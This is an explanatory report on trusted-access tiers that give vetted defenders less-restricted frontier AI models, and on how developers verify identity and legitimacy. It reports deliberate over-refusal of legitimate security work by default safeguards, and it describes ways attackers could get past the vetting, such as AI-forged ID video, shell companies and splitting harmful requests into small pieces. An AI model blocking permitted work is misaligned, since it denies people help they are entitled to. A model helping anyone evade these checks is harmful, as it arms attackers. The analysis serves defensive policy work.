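# Verified-User and Trusted-Access Tiers for Frontier AI Models

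## What a trusted-access tier is and the problem it addresses

A trusted-access tier gives only users the developer has approved access to an AI model with fewer restrictions than the public gets. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, run such tiers for their most capable ("frontier") models. The tiers mostly serve cybersecurity professionals and, on a smaller scale, biologists. In both fields, a professional doing protective work needs much of the help that an attacker would want.

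Some requests to an AI model are dual-use, meaning they may be harmless or harmful depending on who makes them and why. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" to explain why the company set up its program. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an intruder make software do something its owner never intended. A programmer may send the request to fix such flaws, but someone who has stolen a company's source code can send it to break in, and the word "my" doesn't prove ownership. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives a biological example, the question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher has good reason to ask this, but so does someone who wants to alter a virus so that antibodies miss it.

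### Why reading the request is not enough

Every large developer puts default safeguards on its models, meaning the refusals, filters and monitoring that apply to all users who don't have special approval. Developers train the model to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as a request for help stealing passwords. They also use classifiers, which are separate models that read requests or answers and flag or block those that look dangerous. The developer decides how dangerous a request has to look before the classifier blocks it.

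Suppose a thousand people send the vulnerability request in identical words, and ten of them are attackers. The classifier receives the same text each time, so it treats all thousand requests alike. The developer can set it to block the request, which denies 990 people help with legitimate work, or to allow it, which gives ten attackers the help they wanted. A more accurate classifier would not change this, because the text doesn't show which senders are attackers.

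Real requests vary in wording, and the rest of a conversation often holds clues to the user's purpose. Wybitul objects to filters that infer purpose from the chat because an attacker, who also writes the rest of the conversation, can make the purpose up. An attacker can also split a harmful project into harmless-looking questions and ask them one at a time. Wybitul calls the two resulting errors over-refusals (blocking legitimate work) and under-refusals (helping an attacker).

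Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of how much of cybersecurity falls into this gap for Claude Fable 5, a model it opened to the public in June 2026. Its classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four categories. Ransomware and other malware fall under prohibited use, which Anthropic blocks for everyone on Fable 5, though it concedes that defenders regularly use some of the techniques on that list. Debugging, installing patches and reading logs count as benign. Between these are two dual-use categories. "High-risk dual use" covers penetration testing (breaking into a system, with its owner's permission, to find the weak points) and writing exploits, the working attacks that take advantage of a vulnerability. "Low-risk dual use" covers work that leans toward defense, such as scanning systems that anyone can reach over the internet. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful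 work in the high-risk category differ in who is doing it and under what authorization, but a classifier that reads text has no access to either fact.

Anthropic responds by deliberately blocking some harmless or nearly harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get past its classifier. It calls this band of blocked requests a safety margin. It made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and it acknowledges blocking a large fraction of low-risk requests as a result. By October 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said the default safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work".

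Ordinary secure programming mostly falls outside that phrase. According to Anthropic's description that month in *Cyber Verification Program*, any user could still look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, while malware analysis and testing whether an exploit works were more likely to be interrupted. The five-word request, taken at face value, was therefore permitted. However, Fable 5's classifiers do aim to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. This restriction is sensible for a developer that cannot see who is asking, because it depends on the difficulty of the task and not on who the user is. But it also withholds the model's best work from the defenders who could benefit most from it.

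OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced cybersecurity requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them under default safeguards, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for approved users, completed 95.0%. The test counts only completions, so it measures the gap between public and approved access but not how many of the refusals were mistakes.

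Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across frontier models. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, by a security practitioner named Helton, describes a session in which Claude's coding tool stopped with an error about violative cyber content and a link to an application form. Anthropic approved Helton's application a few days later. Helton and the work had not changed, but Anthropic now knew more about who was asking. OpenAI openly makes the same trade-off in biology. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says that the default for the general public will err on the side of caution, with high-level explanation in place of detailed laboratory steps.

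### What a tier adds

A trusted-access tier gives the developer information about the user in addition to the request itself. In the example of the thousand people, the developer could block the request by default but let anyone apply for approval. If the check approves nine in ten defenders and one in ten attackers, 891 defenders get the help they need and 99 are wrongly refused, which are false rejections. One attacker is wrongly approved, which is a false acceptance.

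Compared with answering everyone, the tier in this invented example keeps out nine attackers but also 99 defenders. Compared with blocking everyone, it serves 891 defenders and lets in one attacker. Whether a tier makes the world safer therefore depends partly on what the developer would have done without it. Wybitul argues that a developer can limit verification to requests it would otherwise refuse, so that legitimate users gain an option and lose nothing. That seems right for users, but the effect on safety depends on whether the check is strict enough to deter nearly all adversaries and on how much damage the rest could do.

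The example also assumes that everyone applies. Some attackers will not apply because they do not want to give their names, which helps the developer. Some defenders will not bother with the form or will have no employer to vouch for them, so they will remain under the default safeguards but not be counted as rejections.

### The alternatives

A developer whose model has dangerous capabilities could also keep it in-house. Axios reported that OpenAI did this in August 2026, when it delayed the release of a model called Astra that had reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing. Keeping a model in-house prevents outsiders from misusing it unless they steal it, but it also prevents outside defenders from using it.

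In a preview for named partners, the developer gives access to a short list of organizations it already has reason to trust, so it has little need for an application process. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave companies including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft access to Claude Mythos, a model it had not released (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Organizations left off the list have to seek access some other way. By June, organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for it, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. A government can also influence who gets access. Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) describes how OpenAI restricted a new model that same month at President Trump's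 request.

General release with safeguards opens the model to anyone and relies entirely on the default safeguards to tell users apart. Fable 5 launched this way, with some high-risk cybersecurity and biology questions routed to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. An Anthropic manager told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work might be diverted too.

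The most open option is to publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware, so the developer can no longer check accounts or withdraw approval. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites evidence that further training also easily removes the safeguards inside the model. A trusted-access tier is therefore possible only while the developer keeps the weights private.

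The availability of other models limits what any single tier can achieve. When OpenAI launched its cybersecurity program in February 2026, it expected many capable models to be widely available soon from different providers, some with open weights. An attacker whom OpenAI turns away can try one of those. As these alternatives approach the restricted model's capabilities, the tier offers less protection, and the case for getting the restricted model to defenders early grows stronger.

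Trusted-access tiers are more open than a partner preview but more restricted than a general release, and developers often offer them alongside a general release. On the day it announced Fable 5 for the public, Anthropic offered members of its restricted program an upgrade to Mythos 5. A tier differs from a preview mainly in that outsiders can apply and the developer judges them against criteria. The boundary is blurry, since Anthropic counts Glasswing among its trusted-access programs even though it began as a list of partners.

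### Where the idea came from

The idea is a few years older than the programs. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that AI developers could keep a model themselves and let people use it through an online service, as an alternative to either publishing the model or hiding it. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The developer needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from altering or copying the system to get around the use controls.

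The proposal rests on Shevlane's argument that a developer cannot publish just enough know-how about a model to permit only good uses, because people end up with either too little to do anything or enough to do everything. Researchers at Microsoft faced this problem with a chatbot called DialoGPT. They worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online had a working chatbot, while the rest had a model they could not use to generate replies. Offering a model through an online service avoids this problem because the developer can set rules, watch for violations and revise its decisions later.

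Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, which approved users accessed through the company's servers. OpenAI sorted proposed uses into generally safe ones, forbidden ones, and ones it would judge case by case. The programs of 2025 and 2026 largely expand on the idea that different kinds of user might get different levels of access, which Shevlane's chapter mentions in a single clause.

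The methods for vetting users came from other industries. Banks have long had know-your-customer (KYC) duties, which require them to establish who a customer is and what risk they pose, both before and during service. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that US law requires a bank to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity, and suggests that AI developers do similar vetting before they grant access to dual-use capabilities. It also points to companies that make DNA to order. US guidance recommends that these companies confirm that a customer is a legitimate member of the scientific community, as well as screen the order for dangerous sequences. The second precedent is closer to what an AI developer needs, because proof of identity doesn't show whether someone has a reason to work with a pathogen.

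OpenAI began with biology, saying in June 2025 that it was developing ways to give vetted institutions fuller access. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives no start date, but it describes the post on biosafety as recent, which suggests the program began in mid-2025. OpenAI followed with a cybersecurity program in February 2026, Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak. Its newest model, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, dates from November. Anthropic's two cybersecurity programs had been running for six months by early October, so both date from April.

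OpenAI's later biology programs developed around GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research released in April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). OpenAI's *Request access* page offers the model only to eligible institutions. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, reported an extension for defensive work in May. OpenAI gives no start date for Trusted Access for Biology Research, which covers general-purpose models, but the program's terms mention GPT-Rosalind, so they probably date from April or later.

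| Developer | Program | Field | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Life Science Research Special Access Program | Biology | Mid-2025 (approximate) |
| OpenAI | Trusted Access for Cyber, now Daybreak | Cybersecurity | February 2026 |
| Anthropic | Project Glasswing | Cybersecurity | April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Cyber Verification Program | Cybersecurity | April 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-Rosalind research preview | Biology | April 2026 |
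| OpenAI | Rosalind Biodefense | Biology | May 2026 |
| OpenAI | Trusted Access for Biology Research | Biology | 2026, probably April or later |

### The working parts

These programs differ considerably in strictness, but a tier needs four parts: identity proofing, legitimacy review, unlocking and monitoring. When a penetration tester applies, for example, the developer first verifies that the applicant is the person or company they claim to be. It then judges whether the applicant has a lawful, credible need for the restricted capability. If so, the developer either relaxes the safeguards around a model or provides a version trained to refuse less. After that, it monitors what the tester does with this access and can revoke it.

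Identity proofing, legitimacy review and monitoring each partly cover for weaknesses in the others. A convincing forged passport defeats identity proofing. A genuine tester with a grudge passes identity proofing and may well pass the legitimacy review too. If a criminal takes over a tester's account after the tester was correctly approved, only monitoring can catch it.

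## Checking who the applicant is

A developer can check a penetration tester's identity remotely. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie with a phone. OpenAI also checks individuals who apply to Daybreak, though its instructions describe the steps in less detail.

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), offers a standard for judging such checks. It divides identity proofing into three steps. The provider, meaning whoever runs the check, first collects enough information to single out one person. It then confirms that the applicant's identity document is genuine and its details are accurate. Finally, it confirms that the government issued the document to the applicant. This last step should stop someone who gets through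 the first two with a passport they found.

### Levels of assurance

NIST grades identity proofing by identity assurance level (IAL), which depends on how much evidence the provider collects and how rigorously it checks that evidence. A bank or phone account can count as "fair" evidence if the company checked the customer's identity. "Strong" evidence, such as a driver's license, carries a photo and comes from an issuer under regular public oversight. "Superior" evidence, such as a modern passport with a chip, also contains data that the issuer has digitally signed, so a provider that reads the chip can detect any change to the data.

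| Level | Evidence | Setting | What NIST designed it to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One item of any grade | Remote or on site | Automated mass enrollment, invented identities, use of stolen personal details |
| IAL2 | One superior item, two strong ones, or one strong and one fair | Remote or on site | Targeted attacks, basic forgery, stolen documents |
| IAL3 | As for IAL2, plus a face or other biometric sample that the provider keeps | On site, with a trained agent present or on video at a supervised kiosk | Advanced forgery and more sophisticated deception |

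A photographed driver's license would be enough evidence for IAL1. IAL2 would require either a second item, such as a phone account, or reading a passport's chip. Anthropic's guide mentions neither. However, Persona, the company that runs Anthropic's checks, can consult outside records, and its *Your identity matters. So does your privacy* lists a certification against the NIST standard, but not the level. Anthropic's check may well reach IAL2, but its guide doesn't establish that.

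IAL3, the only level at which NIST addresses advanced forgery, requires applicants to appear in person. Neither company's published instructions ask for this. A foreign intelligence service can presumably produce an advanced forgery, so a remote check is weakest against some of the applicants a developer would most want to keep out.

### The document and the face

The provider checks a document for signs of tampering and for security features such as holograms. If the document has a barcode or a machine-readable strip, the provider compares it with the printed text. NIST also requires the provider to capture the document live, so that an applicant can't submit an edited image. Anthropic similarly accepts only the physical document, not scans, screenshots or photocopies.

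The provider must also compare the applicant's details, including a government-issued number, with the issuer's records or another regulated source. This catches a well-made forgery for a person who doesn't exist, but not one that uses a real person's details.

The selfie is meant to show that the applicant owns the document. Software compares the face in the selfie with the photo on the document, while a separate test looks for evidence that the camera is seeing a live person and not a mask or a picture. NIST sets limits on how often these checks may fail:

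| Check | Attackers it may let through | Genuine applicants it may reject |
|---|---|---|
| Automated document scan | 10% of fake documents | 10% of genuine documents |
| Automated face match | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Test for a live person | Under 7% of imitations | No limit given |
| Detection of forged or altered video | No limit given | No limit given |

These are the worst results NIST will accept, not measurements of how any product performs. NIST requires providers to publish their own test results for document scans and face matching, and to have independent bodies test the face-matching software. In their instructions to applicants, OpenAI and Anthropic give no error rates for the checks they use.

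Which limit matters depends on the attacker. If an impostor uses a stolen genuine passport, the document scan correctly passes it, so the face match has to stop them. NIST allows a stranger's face to match only once in 10,000 tries. A forged passport with the impostor's own photo will pass the face match, so the scan has to catch it, and the scan may miss one fake in ten. The low error rate of face matching is therefore a poor measure of how well a provider resists forgery.

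The 10% figure also depends on which fakes the tester used. A scanner that catches nine in ten crude forgeries might catch far fewer good ones. If the forger has used a real person's details, the one remaining safeguard is a notice that NIST requires the provider to send to an address or phone number it has validated, with instructions for anyone who did not apply. This works only if the notice reaches the real person and they act on it.

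Genuine applicants have to pass both the scan and the face match. If both checks wrongly rejected people at the highest rates NIST allows, about 11% of genuine applicants would fail their first attempt (10% at the scan, then 1% of the rest at the face match). Anthropic allows several attempts and expects a better photo or another ID to fix most failures, but forgers get the extra attempts too. NIST also requires that a face matcher's error rates for any group by sex, age or skin tone be at most 25% worse than its overall rates.

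### AI-made forgeries

All of these checks depend on live video showing what is in front of a camera, and generative AI has made that less certain. In July 2025, NIST warned that every kind of remote identity proofing is in some way vulnerable to AI-made images and video. An attacker can bypass the camera by feeding forged media into the connection between the applicant's device and the provider. A video call with a trained employee is vulnerable too, because the employee is also looking at a video feed.

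NIST requires providers to look for evidence that a real camera produced the video and to analyze it for signs of manipulation. In live calls, staff must also make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move in a certain way. These measures make attacks harder, but NIST acknowledges that live document capture and tests for a live person cannot stop every case. It also sets no maximum error rate for detecting forged media. Providers must instead test their software on available examples and, on request, disclose the miss rates to organizations that rely on their checks. That seems sensible while forgeries are improving, since a test on last year's fakes would be a poor guide to how well the software detects this year's. However, it leaves developers without an official threshold for the type of forgery that worries NIST most.

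By August 2026, OpenAI had found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts in Daybreak Blue, the lower of Daybreak's two access tiers. It apologized and told those users to apply again. OpenAI has not linked the fault to forgery, and in its notice it didn't describe the fault or say how many accounts were affected.

### Lists and location

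Once the provider has a name, it can check it against sanctions lists and other watchlists. OpenAI has used Persona for sanctions screening, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. *An independent code review of Persona's data practices* (Song, 2026), by Persona's chief executive, explains that the company's watchlist check compares the applicant's name, birth date, country and address with public sources. A clear result shows only that the name isn't on the list. Most people who would misuse a hacking tool have never been on a watchlist, and someone who is on one can pass by using another person's identity.

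Location is a less precise check, since the country on a passport and the apparent source of an internet connection are evidence of where someone is, but not proof. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, reported that OpenAI was tightening its restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions. NIST has providers check remote connections for warning signs, such as blocklisted network addresses, and recommends looking for unusual locations or bursts of applications. These checks are more likely to catch someone who submits many applications than a careful person who submits one.

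### Organizations

NIST's guidelines cover only individuals, so they provide no assurance level for a company. Anthropic asks an organization for its legal name, address and business registration number, plus the photo ID of the person applying, who may also have to take a selfie. Matching the company's details to an official register shows that it legally exists. The match doesn't show that the applicant is entitled to act for the company, or that the company does any security work, which the legitimacy review examines.

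Both developers establish that second point by checking that the applicant controls the company's accounts. Anthropic accepts an organization's application only from an owner or administrator of its Claude account, and tells organizations to apply from an email address on their own domain. A customer that uses Claude through a cloud service has to run a command that shows it administers the cloud account. OpenAI lets any employee start an application but requires an administrator to approve and submit it. An impostor would therefore need to take over a real company's systems or set up their own company. The second route is the greater weakness because registering a company is easy in many countries.

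In 2025, OpenAI introduced an organization check for access to advanced models that somewhat limited the second route. Biometric Update reported that one person's ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. A single person could still verify one shell company, but not several in quick succession.

When a developer approves an organization, it also approves employees it has never checked. For its two upper tiers, Anthropic has organizations attest that they run background checks and give access only to accounts on the company's domain. The developer is therefore relying on the employer to know its staff. A good employer knows them far better than the developer could from a selfie check, but the developer has to judge which employers are good.

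### Tying the account to the person

Identity proofing establishes who was in front of the camera on one occasion. The developer also needs some assurance that the same person is using the account a month later, because a thief who takes over an approved account also gets its reduced refusals. NIST has providers attach a login method to the account in the same session as the identity check. If they attach it later, they must confirm again that the right person is present.

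Passwords and texted codes are poor ways to protect a verified account because a fake login page can collect both, a trick called phishing. Passkeys resist phishing. When a user registers a passkey, their device creates a linked private and public key and gives the website only the public one. At each login, the website sends a new random message, the device signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. The signature works only for the web address where the user registered, so a fake page at another address gets nothing it can reuse.

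OpenAI tightened its login rules for individuals in two stages. *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), published in April, required individual members with access to OpenAI's most capable cyber models to turn on a stricter login setting from June 1. The setting disables passwords, codes sent by email or text, and account recovery by email. OpenAI still accepted software passkeys at that stage, some of which a password manager can copy between devices. It then announced that members would need a physical security key by September 1, and later moved the deadline to October 1.

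An individual now needs two login methods, and at least one must be a physical key that meets three conditions. The exact model must hold current certification under FIDO2, the industry standard for such keys. The private key must be impossible to copy off the device. The device must also support attestation, meaning it supplies signed information about its model when the user registers it. Without attestation, OpenAI could not verify that the private key is stored in certified hardware. OpenAI currently rejects two models, the TrustKey T110 and T120.

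Applicants have to secure the account before they can start the identity check. If they later lose access because their security setup no longer qualifies, they have to repeat the check. This rule is sound because someone else could have entered the account while it was less secure. Still, a login with a physical key proves only that someone has the key and can unlock it. A verified user could get around the rule by lending or selling the key, and OpenAI would have to detect the change from the account's activity.

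The rule also makes accounts easier to lose. A user who has lost every login method needs a saved recovery key and must wait 48 hours, and OpenAI's support staff cannot bypass the process. A user who has also lost the recovery keys may never get the account back. *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*, from the research firm Forrester, adds that some keys don't fit all mobile devices and that people with limited dexterity or vision may struggle to use them. Forrester also warns that the requirement could make access to the best models less equal.

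Organizations follow a separate process. In April, OpenAI allowed them to attest that their single sign-on, the company login that gives access to many services, resists phishing. For GPT-6 Cyber, its most permissive model, OpenAI also restricts API access to approved network addresses.

Anthropic's requirements depend on which of three tiers an organization joins. Defense Access covers defensive work, Red Team Access covers authorized attacks on an organization's systems, and Specialized Access covers testing critical infrastructure. Multi-factor authentication, in the table below, means logging in with a second proof of identity besides a password.

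| Tier | Login | API keys | Other controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access, until December 15, 2026 | Multi-factor authentication | Must expire within seven days | None listed |
| Defense Access, from December 15, 2026 | Phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication | Not allowed | None listed |
| Red Team Access | Phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication | Turned off | Company-domain accounts, organization-controlled devices, limits on outbound network traffic, background checks |
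| Specialized Access | As for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on | Turned off | As for Red Team Access, plus managed devices with malware protection |

The rules on API keys address a weakness that better employee logins don't fix. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request to the model, and it works for anyone who copies it. Programmers sometimes leave them in shared code by accident. A seven-day limit means a stolen key stops working within a week, but that is still plenty of time for an attacker with a specific target. Anthropic recommends that organizations move to workload identity federation, in which a program proves its identity through the organization's own systems and receives a credential that expires quickly.

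Anthropic's application checklist for the two upper tiers still lists weekly replacement of API keys, but its console keeps those tiers inactive until an administrator turns the keys off. Anthropic can enforce that setting itself, which it can't do with a background check, so the technical controls are the more dependable part of the list.

### What the verification firm keeps

To get fuller access to a model, a security researcher has to give a passport image and a photo of their face to a company they may never have heard of. The verification vendor Persona may collect contact details, ID images, photos or video, and technical data about the applicant's device, and it may add data from outside sources. Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026) also lists government ID numbers and automated checks of the selfie for a repeated pose or an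 implausible age. Persona's clients choose which checks to run. OpenAI uses Persona for age checks in ChatGPT, but its Daybreak instructions don't name the firm that verifies applicants.

Anthropic leaves the ID and selfie images on Persona's systems and can view them there, for instance to review an appeal. It decides how long Persona keeps them, but its guide for applicants doesn't say how long that is. Song says that Persona's software limits the retention of biometric data to three years, and that Persona advises clients to delete the data immediately after verification unless regulations require otherwise. His source for the three-year limit is a code review by the security firm Trail of Bits, which spent three engineering weeks on Persona's source code and found no evidence against the claims it tested. Persona gave the reviewers no access to customer data, and Song concedes that a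 company determined to hide something could do so outside the code.

Persona commissioned the review after security researchers reported on February 16, 2026, that they had found its code on the open internet. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the nearly 2,500 accessible files described 269 possible checks, including facial recognition against watchlists. The researchers linked the server hosting the files to a US government authorization program.

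In *Post-incident review*, Harris (2026), Persona's director of security, confirms the exposure and attributes it to an engineer who had left source maps on a test site. Source maps turn the compressed code that a web browser downloads back into readable form. Harris says that the site held no customer data and that Persona took it down within an hour of learning of the researchers' post. The published reports describe exposed code, and none shows that anyone's ID leaked. The code could still help an attacker somewhat, since Persona compresses and disguises it partly to make its fraud detection harder to study. Harris argues that the important checks run on Persona's servers, where readable browser code doesn't help.

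The greater danger is that applicants' records could be stolen. In 2025, hackers obtained the government IDs of more than 70,000 users of the chat platform Discord through 5CA, an outside customer support firm. A similar theft from a trusted-access tier could also give an attacker a list of people who do sensitive security work and have access to unusually permissive models.

Providers can reduce this risk by collecting less information. With some digital credentials, the issuer signs each detail separately so that the holder can reveal one without the others. A person could prove that they are over 18, for example, without giving a name or a birth date. NIST accepts signed credentials from a phone wallet as evidence at IAL2, and they are harder to forge than a plastic card shown to a camera. Anthropic nevertheless refuses mobile driver's licenses and other digital IDs, and doesn't explain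 why in its guide.

For a cybersecurity tier, the useful detail might be that a recognized body has certified the applicant as a penetration tester. But a developer that learned only this could not check the applicant against a sanctions list or recognize someone it had already removed. The verification firm could do both and send the developer just the result. Persona's Relay service works roughly this way and limits what the client can see. The firm would still have to handle the documents, and it is hard to decide how long it should keep them. Deleting them immediately protects applicants from a theft like the one at 5CA, but also destroys the photo that would expose a banned user who returns under a new name. NIST permits providers to search stored faces for a match if the searches wrongly flag no more than one applicant in 1,000 and a person reviews each match before the provider turns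 anyone away.

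## Judging whether the applicant's work is legitimate

A criminal with a valid passport and no record can pass every identity check described so far, and so can an honest tester who later decides to sell what they find. Identity proofing gives the developer a name to hold responsible, which deters some people, but it doesn't show what the person wants the model for. To assess that in the legitimacy review, the developer has to rely on indirect evidence. It estimates how applicants will behave from what they do for a living, who vouches for them and what they have done before.

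### Rules for uses and rules for users

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* divides the review into a policy on uses and a policy on users. To write the use policy, the developer works out how people could use the model to do harm, weighs that against the benefits, and decides which purposes qualify. A developer might, for example, allow tests of a hospital's network with the hospital's consent and forbid ransomware for everyone. Applicants then submit a statement of intended use. The paper compares this to universities requiring a review body to approve protocols for dual-use research.

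The user policy covers identity and trustworthiness. The paper borrows from banks the practice of investigating higher-risk customers more closely. A bank may ask who ultimately owns a company, search the news for links to crime, and review past transactions by hand. An AI developer could similarly read an applicant's past queries to the model.

At the application stage, the developer has to rely mostly on the user policy, because an attacker can invent a statement of intended use as easily as the context of a chat. The statement becomes more useful after approval, when the developer can compare it with the user's actual requests.

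Past queries are better evidence because the developer already holds them and the applicant can't rewrite them. However, a new account has no history, and a patient attacker can build up a harmless one. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists past queries among its published criteria, although the "trust signals" that OpenAI mentions could include them. Knowing who owns a company would also help expose a shell company, but Anthropic doesn't list owners among the details it requires.

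### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 6, 2026. The new version combines Project Glasswing with an earlier program that had a single level of access. Anthropic lists the work each tier covers and forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion, election interference, physical damage and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working.

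| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations only | Organizations only |
| Evidence | Identity or business verification and a description of the work | The same, plus proof of testing work, such as certifications, accreditation, credited vulnerabilities or client references | Proof of authority to test such systems and details of what Red Team Access doesn't allow |
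| What organizations attest to | Basic login and API-key controls | Stricter login controls, background checks, control of accounts, devices and network traffic | As for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and managed devices |
| Approved users | No default limit, but an individual's approval covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

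The requirements for Defense Access are light. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report, describes eligible researchers as having a record of reported vulnerabilities. Anthropic's own rules mention individual researchers without that condition. Reviewers may still look for a record, but applicants could not tell this from the rules.

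The evidence for Red Team Access depends on who is applying. A red team attacks an organization's systems, with permission, to test its defenses. Several options below involve CVE, the public catalog of known software vulnerabilities. Its entries can credit the person or company that found the flaw.

| Applicant | What Anthropic asks for |
|---|---|
| Testing firm with outside recognition | One of these in the firm's own name: authority to assign CVE numbers, a recent CVE credit, a testing accreditation such as CREST, or full membership in FIRST, an association of incident response teams |
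| Smaller testing firm without any of those | All of these: a business registration at least one year old, public information about its testing services, two testers with offensive security certifications, and one item from the past year (a client's reference, or a redacted test report or statement of work) |
| In-house red team | Proof of the organization's security program, the team's name, lead and approximate size, confirmation that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and one of these: certifications, public work or a redacted internal test report |
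| Government red team | As for an in-house team, but without proof of a security program |

An in-house team can use an annual report, a security certificate, an audit report, or a bug bounty program that has paid outsiders to report flaws for at least a year to prove that its organization has a security program. Operators of critical infrastructure can instead cite a security obligation in their sector, but must also show that they appear in that sector's registry. Anthropic warns every applicant that meeting the listed requirements doesn't guarantee approval.

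Specialized Access is for a small group. A company doesn't qualify just by running a power grid, and Anthropic expects Defense Access to suit most infrastructure operators. Anthropic and the US government together review each application for Specialized Access in depth. According to Claims Journal, existing Glasswing members will move into this tier. Anthropic's rules don't specify what the government checks or who decides if the two disagree, so an applicant can't easily tell whose standard it has to meet.

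Organizations that apply for an upper tier and qualify for a lower one receive the lower tier while they wait. Applicants Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. The short wait helps honest applicants who sent the wrong document or applied from the wrong account. It also lets impostors keep testing which evidence works, although each attempt gives Anthropic another record of the same person or company.

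### OpenAI's routes

OpenAI has separate applications for individuals, enterprises and governments. An individual must be at least 18, have a paid plan, secure their account and pass the identity check. OpenAI may also ask what defensive work the applicant plans to do, but its published requirements don't include a certification or a record of past work. Individuals can apply only for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, though a few have the upper tier, Daybreak Red, as exceptions.

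According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an enterprise may have to complete business verification with Persona. OpenAI then runs its own eligibility and suitability checks. A company that wants Daybreak Red has to ask its OpenAI account representative.

The enterprise form relies heavily on contract law. By signing it, a company promises OpenAI that its answers are true, that it will report any changes, and that only its own staff will use the access, and only for authorized security work. A false answer is a material breach. If the company breaks the terms and a third party makes a claim, the company must cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual limits on its liability. For government access, the work must support an approved government mission, a government environment or protected infrastructure that the government has validated. Contractors may use the access only for that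 work.

OpenAI says it weighs identity and trust checks, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It doesn't publish a list of qualifying documents like the one Anthropic publishes for Red Team Access. Before applying, a testing firm can therefore work out fairly well what Anthropic wants, but it has to guess what would satisfy OpenAI.

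### Narrow manual vetting or broad automated vetting

This is a little surprising, because OpenAI has made the stronger public case for objective criteria. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026) announced that OpenAI was expanding its program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI wanted clear criteria, such as strong identity verification, and planned to automate the process over time. It argued that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Small organizations need defending too, and reviewers who rely on personal judgment tend to favor applicants they already know.

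Anthropic limited access because of the danger of the model. When it expanded Project Glasswing in June, it argued that a general release of models this capable would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Until those safeguards existed, it gave priority to essential infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers. If a model's safeguards are unreliable, wrongly accepting an applicant can do more damage, which is a good reason to examine fewer applicants more closely.

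Anthropic also found a way to help defenders without vetting each of them as a direct user. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest arrangement is direct access, where a malicious user can try to steer the model. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product can have Mythos 5 scan their code, list flaws and suggest fixes, but they can't ask it for an exploit. This seems sensible for companies that mainly want their own code fixed. It doesn't help penetration testers much, because they need to direct the model themselves.

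Both companies have a mix of commercial and protective motives. Axios observed that selective access lets both keep dangerous capabilities away from the public while still making money from them. OpenAI says that a purchase or contract alone doesn't guarantee approval.

In practice, the two approaches have moved closer together. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and accepts individuals who provide little evidence beyond their identity. OpenAI limits Daybreak Red to organizations, and its account staff handle requests. Both companies therefore check applicants for the upper tier more closely than those for the lower tier. This roughly matches the risks, since an attacker gains more from a mistake in the upper tier.

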